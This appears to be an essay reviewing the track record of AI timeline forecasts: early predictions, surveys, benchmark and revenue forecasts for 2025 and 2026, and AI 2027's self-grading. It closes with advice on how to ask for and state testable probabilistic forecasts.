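Some critics think AI company leaders' dates are too early, and others think superforecasters' dates are too late. Readers can test both complaints against past forecasts. Optimism bias here means a tendency to date AI too early, and pessimism bias a tendency to date it too late, whether or not the forecaster expects AI to be good for people. Kokotajlo fears that AI could kill almost everyone, but if it arrives later than he expects, he will still have shown optimism bias.

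The earliest dates forecast for human-level AI passed without it, but particular AI abilities have mostly arrived sooner than recent forecasts predicted.

### Predictions from the first decades of AI

AI has a reputation for promising too much. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced famous predictions to their sources and found that the optimism was real, but that it peaked between 1956 and 1973 and some accounts exaggerate it. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected such a machine around 1994, sixteen years later than his earlier date.

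Some well-known examples are weaker evidence of optimism than they seem. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face service, so he may not have meant human-level AI. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

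Respondents to the only early survey were more cautious. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The first two groups, more than half of the respondents, were wrong by 2022. But the median answer was 50 years, while medians of 20 to 40 years were common in the surveys that AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compared it with. The 1972 median is rough because the survey apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years.

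Muehlhauser found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s mostly involved narrow commercial programs. The experts who famously predicted human-level AI too early were therefore mainly a few people in one generation, and their mistakes are a weak reason to discount every later forecaster.

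### Whether people expect AI within their own lifetimes

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed that people predict exciting technologies will arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time for them to benefit. He named this the Maes–Garreau law, partly after the computer scientist Pattie Maes. She had noticed the pattern among people predicting that they would upload their minds into computers, but nobody kept her data.

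Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of published predictions to test the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong reduced 95 of the predictions to a single date each. He and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 of these, and they rejected the law because only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the estimated death.

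Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. A date twenty years away seems relevant, but the predictor may have retired before anyone can check it. Among the predictions they classed as expert, 21 of 62 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The two concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from amateur predictions and from the failed ones.

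The comparison with amateurs rested on a mistake. Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts surveys, found no column in the data that separated experts from everyone else. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each person reached a date. One of its labels, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and amateurs who relied on experts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was an error.

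Armstrong then redid the analysis with people sorted by occupation.

| Group | Dated AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Dated AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, though the data are sparse. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last.

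The rejection of the lifetime theory has held up better. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the database that leaves out duplicates and survey summaries and contains 65 predictions. The correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. If people dated AI to fit their lifespans, older people would have predicted much shorter waits. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* takes this as evidence against wishful thinking in general, but notes that human-level AI wouldn't directly save anybody from dying. The law might still hold for mind uploading.

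The cleaned data showed signs of a lean towards early dates. The six oldest predictions, all from before 1980, gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. People who volunteered a date in public also tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. We would expect this if people with surprising views are keener to publish them.

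In forecasts made since 2000, the median date had been 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that the field's dates are probably decades too early because the field attracts enthusiasts, though it admits that the AGI researchers might know more. The Metaculus median for general AI is now November 2030, earlier than the AGI researchers' 2033. That is another forecast, not an outcome, but it makes adding decades to the field's dates harder to defend.

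All of these tests look for suspicious patterns in the dates, but such a pattern can have an innocent explanation. For example, an honest forecaster's date can move later year after year.

Failed predictions have a different problem, which is that until AGI arrives, only dates that were too early can be proven wrong. We know that a forecast of 2000 was too early, but we can't yet know whether a forecast of 2090 is too late. A list of failed AGI dates would therefore contain only optimistic ones, even if most forecasters were too pessimistic. Forecasts of smaller milestones avoid this problem because the milestones arrive soon enough to show whether a forecast was too early or too late.

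### Forecasts for 2025

In a 2016 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 smaller milestones, such as writing a high-school essay. Scott Alexander checked these predictions a few years later in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. He found no clear lean toward optimism or pessimism and judged the researchers "just right".

In other exercises, whether forecasters were too optimistic or too pessimistic depended on the subject. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. They overestimated growth in computing power, in measures of research publishing and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators.

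Epoch AI scored a larger set of forecasts for 2025, made by 421 people who came mainly from the newsletter and social media followers of the AI Digest website. This is the group of mostly junior AI professionals in which half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems, human experts = 1 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
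| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers and technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

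Across the five benchmarks, the median forecast was close on two, too high on one and too low on two. Some of this accuracy came from the survey's timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the reported FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this jump alone took the score past the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025.

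Revenue was the largest miss. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the real total at the end of that year was $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, to about $19 billion at most, but it grew almost fivefold. One of the groups most bullish about AI underestimated how fast people would start paying for it, and also overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

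Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is far off if they don't believe the scores measure progress towards it. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades on such grounds, while Lifland puts more trust in benchmarks.

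### Forecasts for 2026

Benjamin Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, published a wider comparison in October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. Experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly overestimated it a little.

He included his own mistakes. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and AI scored 53% a year before that.

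These gaps look enormous partly because a test score can rise slowly for years and then quickly without any change in the underlying pace. Todd says he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Measuring the error in time is fairer, and by that measure AI was more than three years ahead of his forecast on FrontierMath.

His other mistake was about the trend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. The faster pace held. His hedge was reasonable, but many of the panel's misses may come from the same one. If so, like the four AI misses in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they are closer to one large error than to a dozen independent ones.

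Some forecasts were out of date within weeks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists to forecast the longest METR time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

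The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight hours in September 2027, but the median expert's date for eight hours was 2030. Medians of separate questions need not agree exactly, but a gap of more than two years suggests the experts expected the trend to slow sharply almost immediately after 2026. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public gave 2037.

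Todd's ranking may already be out of date for the superforecasters. In this LEAP wave they expected longer time horizons than the experts did, and they dated AGI to 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Both dates assume that the panel will agree that AGI arrived before 2100. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on a test of forecasting skill by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

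That forecast may also have put the date too late. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the institute was comparing improving machines with human scores frozen in 2024. Both have a stake, since de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and Good Judgment's business is human forecasting. Matching human forecasters is also not the same as beating them, so the forecast is still unresolved.

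### The mathematics forecast

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI researchers gave a median forecast of 2054, thirty years away, for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Twenty-one months later, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

There had been some warning. In May 2026, according to The Washington Post, OpenAI said that an internal model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture. Todd writes that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

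An event can arrive before the median of a good forecast, but this one arrived very early. A forecaster with a median of 30 years and a lognormal curve with σ = 1 would have given it a 0.2% chance of happening within 21 months. With a much wider curve, σ = 1.5, the chance would have been 3%.

Other groups were less wrong but still expected progress to be too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

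Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035 and about a one in four chance of a date before 2030. The question requires that an AI work independently and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal. A solution announced in September 2026 therefore doesn't settle it, and the official date may come a year or more after the problem is solved.

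Armstrong and Sotala had foreseen the difficulty in 2012. They separated progress that needs only money and hard work, which people can estimate fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Mathematicians seldom predict when a famous problem will be solved, because nobody knows how far away the missing idea is. Forecasts that depend on a new idea need a much wider spread. The researchers' median was far too late, but more importantly, nobody knew enough to justify giving 2054 with a narrow interval.

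### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

AI 2027 is useful for this purpose because it makes many dated predictions, and its authors have graded them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the pace of progress on each numerical prediction, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast as predicted. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, with most non-numerical predictions on schedule. By July, with more data, a preliminary figure was 75%.

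The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. AI scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. The estimated speed-up of AI companies' own software work was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had decided that their starting estimate was too high. Time horizons were on schedule (1.04) compared with a typical run of their 2025 model, but well behind (0.66) compared with the faulty graph that titotal had criticised.

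The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. The analysis averaged them within categories and then averaged the categories, which its authors think is the better method. Averaging all the predictions directly gives 75% with February's data, and the median prediction was at 84%. The choice of method changes the result more than five months of new data did.

At 65% of the story's pace, everything after its publication in April 2025 takes about 1.5 times as long (1/0.65), which makes its dates later. In the story, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, 33 months after publication.

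| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

The authors think a constant pace is too generous, because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow. Allowing for this slowdown moved the 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The AI 2027 team graded its own forecast, but the grades are unflattering and the team published the data. The grades fit Alexander's description of the story as a fast scenario with perhaps a one in five chance of being too slow. AI 2027 has so far been too optimistic on timing, yet Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period. It was too cautious in one respect, as it had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

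### What company leaders predicted

The AI Forecast Ledger is a website that grades prominent public predictions against dated evidence. In September 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled forecasts, one of which had come true. The correct forecast, that AI would reach gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, was the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet. Of the four that failed, one was the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and the other three came from company leaders.

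| Who | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
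| Altman | AGI, "probably" | January 2029 | Not yet due |
| Musk | AI smarter than all people combined | 2030 | Not yet due |

The wording of Musk's claims, and of the longer-range claims by Amodei and Altman, comes from Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

Three misses out of three is weak evidence, because the sample is tiny and the Ledger deliberately collects the loudest claims. Two AI models check its verdicts, and some are debatable. For example, it marks Altman's prediction about agents as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo called a similar prediction in AI 2027, that AI would function more like an employee in 2025, "fairly accurate", citing the rapid growth of Anthropic's coding agent.

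A simple pass or fail also treats a forecast that came true six months late like one that never came true. Todd measured lateness instead. He estimated that what a company leader expected in six months usually took between six and 18. That is optimism bias, but he found it smaller than most other people's error in the opposite direction.

Todd's rule comes from near-term claims and may not hold for longer-term ones. If it did, Anthropic's March 2025 expectation of powerful AI about two years later would point to a date between early 2027 and early 2031.

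In autumn 2025, a blog post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, tried to make Anthropic's date testable. It took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all the remote scientific work at most individual companies, and most office jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction fails if AI is obviously not capable of this by the start of July 2027. The post gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

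The author's main reason for the 6% estimate was that the date required much faster progress than the trend. METR's time horizons were then on course to reach about three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. AI passed that mark in spring 2026, more than seven months early, so the 6% rests partly on a forecast that proved too slow.

The post also worked backwards from March 2027 to set out what should happen before then if Anthropic was right. AI would make the company's research engineers 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and about five times as fast in September. In August, Kokotajlo's median guess for the speed-up of software engineers at AI companies was 2, which would put progress about five months behind that schedule. The survey of Anthropic's staff suggested 4, which would be almost on schedule. People are poor judges of their own speed, so the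 lower figure is probably safer, but both are ahead of the post's own forecast of about 2 by early 2027.

The schedule's next step is full automation of research engineering in December 2026. Even Kokotajlo's median for the similar Automated Coder milestone is November 2027. The evidence therefore still suggests that Anthropic's forecast will prove too early, though by less than the post expected.

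The code prediction shows why leaders' claims can be hard to use even when they include deadlines. Redwood's author thinks the share of code AI writes is a poor measure. Anthropic's employees reported working only 20% to 40% faster when AI was probably already writing most of the company's code. A leader could be right about the 90% figure and still lead listeners to badly overestimate how much had changed.

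Some critics suspect that executives always predict AGI the same number of years away. In a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd's 2025 article, a reader recalled that Amodei had said two to three years in a podcast interview 20 months earlier and was still saying it. The reader compared him to Musk, who promised self-driving cars within about a year almost every year from 2015. But the date Anthropic gave in writing in early 2025 was late 2026 or early 2027, which was less than two years away, so its date had slipped by less than the time that had passed. Hassabis doesn't fit the suspicion, because in 2026 he moved his range to earlier dates.

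### From a missed benchmark to an AGI date

Todd concluded from his review that he had underestimated how fast AI was progressing. Forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks may also be predicting AGI too late, but that inference requires an assumption about how far benchmark performance is from AGI.

Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster expected AI to master the standard tests in five years and reach AGI fifteen years later, in 2045. AI instead masters the tests in one year. The forecaster can respond in several ways.

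| What the forecaster concludes | Time still needed after the tests | New AGI date |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tests came sooner | 15 years | 2041 |
| Everything is moving five times as fast | 3 years | 2029 |
| The tests were easier than they looked and measure little | 19 years | 2045 |

The benchmark result is the same in each row, so it can't be used to choose between them. The survey that Epoch AI scored provides some direct evidence of this, because respondents with early and late HLMI dates forecast the 2025 benchmarks about equally well. If respondents with early dates had been more accurate, that would have been a reason to trust the early dates.

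Evidence about the remaining distance must come from what AI does outside tests, and it is mixed. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, which real research with millions of lines of code doesn't have. Redwood's author expected at least a year, and plausibly a few, between AI mastering the easier programming tests and AI fully automating engineering at an AI company. Epoch AI also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

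Revenue is the best counterexample, because customers pay for use, not test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment by October. In November, a long-running Stanford study of AI concluded that the technology "is not yet paying its way", according to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026).

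The lag is weaker evidence for a late AGI date than it may seem. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, so an economy could look ordinary until shortly before AGI, or for some time after it. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also expected most of the economy to carry on much as normal for a while. Since both sides predicted the lag, it can't count heavily against either.

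Few of the dates forecast for AGI have arrived. Musk's 2025 date passed without it, and Anthropic's will be settled next year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated claims, found that many of the people who made predictions that year expected very large effects by 2030. Dates in the 2040s and later remain untested.

A missed date does not always count against the person who gave it. Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027. If that month ends without one, the result will be what both of them thought was 90% likely.

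## Asking for a forecast and stating one

Readers will be able to score the 10% that Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave for January 2027 because both named the event and put a probability on the date. Most published dates lack a named event or a probability. The person asking can usually prevent this with a few minutes' preparation, and a forecaster who gets a poor question can improve it before answering.

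### Questions to put to a forecaster

The asker should first write down the event and the decision that depends on it. An official planning a five-year retraining scheme needs to know how likely AI is to do certain jobs by 2031, and a date for AGI won't tell them. Once the event is settled, the questions are short:

1. By what year is there a 10% chance that this will have happened? A 90% chance? A 50% chance?
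2. What is the chance that it will have happened by the end of 2028, 2031 and 2036? (Use whichever years matter to the decision.)
3. What is the chance that it never happens?
4. Are you assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down?
5. What would you have said from your own evidence alone, before hearing what other people think?

A forecast needs to define the event and say how to judge whether it has happened. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a prediction its author made in January 2026, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of news about AI proving theorems, the author decided that the prediction had failed, but then found this less clear than expected. Proving a theorem is different from getting a paper accepted, which can take more than a year at a leading journal. The forecast needed to say whether submission, acceptance or publication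 would count.

Borderline cases are easier to settle in advance. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. Similarly, someone asking for a forecast can decide beforehand whether it would count if AI could do the work at a hundred times the cost of a person, or if one company had the system and kept it secret.

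The first two questions describe the same belief in different ways. In the AI Impacts survey, each respondent saw only one version, and the forecast wait for HLMI was twice as long under one version as under the other. A single forecaster can answer both and compare the results. Halstead published figures of both kinds for an Automated Coder in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The model gave 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. The lowered figures fit on one curve with the dates Halstead gave for 10%, 50% and 90%.

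| Chance of an Automated Coder | 10% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By January of | 2027 | 2029 | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |

A forecaster's answers often conflict. Someone might name 2040 as the year by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, then give it a 30% chance by 2040. The asker can offer an imaginary choice between a prize if the event happens by 2040 and the same prize if a coin lands heads. The forecaster has to pretend that the prize would keep its value after AGI. Someone who prefers the coin thinks the event is less than 50% likely by 2040, so their median is later than that. If the answers still conflict, the asker should record both, because the gap shows how loosely the forecaster holds either one.

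Guides to expert elicitation usually advise asking for the outer values before the middle one, which is why 50% comes last in the first question. People who have just named a middle year tend to give too narrow a range around it.

A survey needs to ask about "never" separately. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom began in 2012. For each of three probabilities, respondents chose a year up to 5000 or ticked a box marked "never". That was better than forcing sceptics to invent a year, but a tick is hard to interpret. Someone who chose 2050 for 50% and "never" for 90% might give the event a 55% chance of ever happening, or an 89% chance. A tick also can't be averaged. Even with the ticks left out, one group's median year for a 50% chance was 2048 and its average was 2092, because a few answers were very late and none could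 be earlier than the survey.

A survey can avoid this by asking directly how likely the event is, as LEAP did for AGI before 2100. Forecasters should then say whether the years they give assume that the event happens.

### What the forecaster should add

A forecaster who has taken other people's views into account should say where. Kokotajlo disclosed this in August for one input to his forecast, how long the speed-up from AI coding takes to double. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied about 3.6 months, but he used five, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the doubling was slower. In his simple model, using 3.6 months would bring an Automated Coder in about 15 months instead of 21. Because he deferred to Lifland, anyone averaging their two forecasts would count some of Lifland's judgement twice.

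Deference can also change the shape of a forecast. One forecaster, writing on the forum page for the Forethought essay, said that taking other people's views into account widened their distribution and moved its median later, but also raised the chance of a very early arrival. They found it hard to separate this forecast completely from their own view, which came from talking to many people. Even so, a rough answer to the fifth question is more useful than none.

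Every forecast should include the date it was made, and every revision should come with a reason, ideally one that specifies whether the world, the method or the question changed. In August the AI Futures Project's members started allowing for the time it takes to retrain a model with new software, which made very fast progress after an Automated Coder less likely in their simulation. They also decided to forecast what would happen without a slowdown. Neither change came from news about AI, and readers who saw only the new dates couldn't have known that.

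### Repairing "AGI 2027"

Nathan Benaich and his colleagues sensibly want each forecast in their annual State of AI Report (2026) to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline, so that they can grade it a year later. They keep the original wording and publish a reason for every grade. Their *AI predictions for 2027* lists nine new forecasts. Eight describe events, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule about who is liable when an AI agent buys something, and the ninth reads only "AGI 2027."

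The entry has no definition or probability, and the team that wrote it will also grade it. Lee reports that the explanation on the review's website amounts to one sentence, that AI is advancing so fast that its makers expect AGI in 2027. Benaich (2026) does offer evidence of speed in *State of AI Report 2026*, noting that in August Claude led 26% of the model research that Anthropic measures, up from under 1% in February. He also writes that no one has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement.

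His team has had this trouble before. In 2018 they predicted that deep learning would keep dominating the discussion of AI, and a year later they gave themselves a partial hit because it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". If the next review comes out in October 2027, as this one did in October 2026, they will also have to grade the new forecast before its deadline, with nearly three months of the year left.

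The repaired version below uses LEAP's definition of AGI so readers can compare the two forecasts. Benaich published no probabilities, so the ones here are illustrative. The word "expect" suggests a chance above 50%.

| Part of the forecast | Published | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "AGI" | A commercially available AI system beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour |
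| Deadline | "2027" | 31 December 2027 |
| Chance by the deadline | None | 55% (illustrative) |
| 10%, 50% and 90% dates | None | March 2027, November 2027 and 2032 (illustrative) |
| Chance that it doesn't happen before 2100 | None | 3% (illustrative) |
| Judge | The review's own team | A majority of LEAP's panel, asked in January 2028 |
| Assumption | None | No government or company deliberately slows AI down |
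| Date of the forecast | October 2026 | 8 October 2026 |

On a slide, this could shrink to "We see a 55% chance that AI will outperform top professionals at almost all desk work by the end of 2027", with the rest in a note. That is longer than "AGI 2027", but people can score it. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a 55% forecast gets 0.20 if the event happens and 0.30 if it doesn't. A 5% forecast would get 0.90 if the event happens and almost zero if it doesn't.

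The repaired forecast also shows a disagreement that the original hid. The median answers to LEAP's question about this kind of AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June, imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039. A forecaster who really believed 55% by the end of 2027 would be far above the panel and should explain why.

Probabilities would improve the rest of the record too. Benaich's team has graded 69 forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 as hits, or 48%. That would be a good result if the team had given most of them a 45% chance and a poor one if it had been 80% sure, but nobody can tell which because the forecasts didn't include probabilities.

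Lee offers two defences of the original. First, it may be closer to a declaration for the review's tenth anniversary than to a measurement. Second, AGI has no agreed definition, and the date depends largely on which one a forecaster chooses. AGI is decades away under a strict definition and already here under a loose one. Leaving the term undefined could then be the honest choice. But a forecaster in that position could give two definitions with a date for each, which would show readers how much the date depends on the definition.

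### The case for one number

Benaich's team makes a good argument for naming a date. "A forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast", they write about their own misses. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They graded this a miss because it didn't happen within the year, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. If they had predicted it for "the coming years", they could have counted it as a hit without learning anything about their timing.

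A precise forecast that turns out wrong can be informative in other ways. They also predicted that a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents. Agents did start buying things, but no retailer was known to have passed 5%. Lee thinks this was the most useful of the previous year's forecasts, because the threshold showed that the change was real but still small.

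Lifland said on AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific ones is more valuable. He and Kokotajlo explain that, because they put many concrete predictions into AI 2027, they could measure how far reality lagged behind the story and use the result as another way to forecast. In August, Kokotajlo moved his date for an Automated Coder one month earlier because of that result.

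People also remember a single year. With AI 2027, the public remembered the year but missed the footnote. In the Forethought essay, Ord warns that when a named year passes without incident, people may dismiss both the person who named it and the community around them. He says academics may hope that listeners will hear a median, but most hear "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

The most serious objection to ranges is that forecasters can use them to avoid being proved wrong. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, and a critic could reasonably ask what outcome would count against it. A scoring rule deals with this problem. It can compare, for example, a confident forecaster whose lognormal forecast has a median of 4 years and σ = 0.5 with a cautious one whose forecast has a median of 12 years and σ = 1.4.

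| When the event happens | Forecaster who gave that moment more probability | By what factor |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 years | Confident | 3.8 |
| After 12 years | Cautious | 4.0 |
| After 25 years | Cautious | About 260 |

A logarithmic scoring rule converts those ratios into points. The cautious forecaster loses points for vagueness if the confident one is right, and the confident one loses far more if the event comes very late. It is therefore fair to call a wide range evasive only when nobody scores the forecasts. AGI forecasts may not be scored for decades, so people who prefer wide ranges should also forecast nearer events that will test them.

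An asker who can use only one number should say how they will judge it, because the best answer depends on the penalty for error. As with LEAP's question about votes, a penalty proportional to the error makes the median the best answer, and a penalty proportional to the squared error makes it the mean. If only the exact year counts as correct, the best answer is the mode. For the lognormal forecast with a median of 10 years and σ = 1, the mean is 16.5 years and the mode is 3.7 years.

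### Whether a full distribution is still too precise

Some critics think even a full probability distribution is too precise. Suppose a forecaster wonders whether their median should be 2040 or 2050, finds arguments for both, and can't tell which are stronger. To publish a curve, they have to pick one year for the median. On this view, they should honestly report only that their median is somewhere between 2040 and 2050, without saying where. That report would still be informative, since they might be sure that 2100 is too late for the median.

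Forecasters' behaviour gives this some support. In a comment under the AI Futures Project's April update, one person compared their medians for three milestones with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at their numbers more carefully, with no new developments in AI in between, they decided that the comparison had been inaccurate and added that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

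A common reply is that the forecaster could average the two curves into one wider curve that reflects the doubt. The critic will ask why the two should count equally, since the forecaster has no better reason for equal weights than for 2040. But the critic's imprecise range, taken strictly, has the same problem, because its ends also need defending. Someone who says "between 2040 and 2050" can't explain why the range doesn't start in 2038.

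Defenders of exact probabilities and defenders of imprecise ones disagree about what a forecast is for. Suppose an official should act if the chance of an event by 2035 is above 40%, and the forecaster says it is between 20% and 60%. The official still has to decide whether to act, so defenders of exact probabilities say the forecaster has left the hardest judgment to someone who knows less. Defenders of imprecision reply that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and that an invented 45% would hide this from the person who most needs to know it. Imprecise forecasts are also much harder to score, which again raises the worry about evasion.

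Critics are right that a median of "December 2030" suggests knowledge that nobody has, but forecasters can still give numbers. They can round them, say which assumption they trust least, and give the date that results from changing it, as Kokotajlo did when he gave both a best guess and a lower bound for how much AI speeds up programmers. Someone asking for a forecast can also repeat the questions two weeks later. If the median moves from 2040 to 2046 with no news in between, the forecaster can claim no more than "the early to mid 2040s".

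### Choosing a format

Halstead's forecast for an Automated Coder shows what each format keeps. The last row uses the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. On that scale, "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66% and "likely" means at least 66%.

| Format | Halstead's forecast | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| One median | Even odds by January 2029 | How early or late it could be |
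| Two points | 50% by January 2029, 80% by January 2035 | The chance that it is almost here |
| Three percentiles | 10% by January 2027, 50% by January 2029, 90% by January 2050 | Where the late dates are concentrated |
| Five percentiles | The three above, plus 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 | Very little, but few people could repeat it |
| Chart | A curve through those points | Exact figures, unless someone labels them |
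| Words with fixed meanings | About as likely as not by January 2029, likely by January 2035 | The difference between 70% and 99% |

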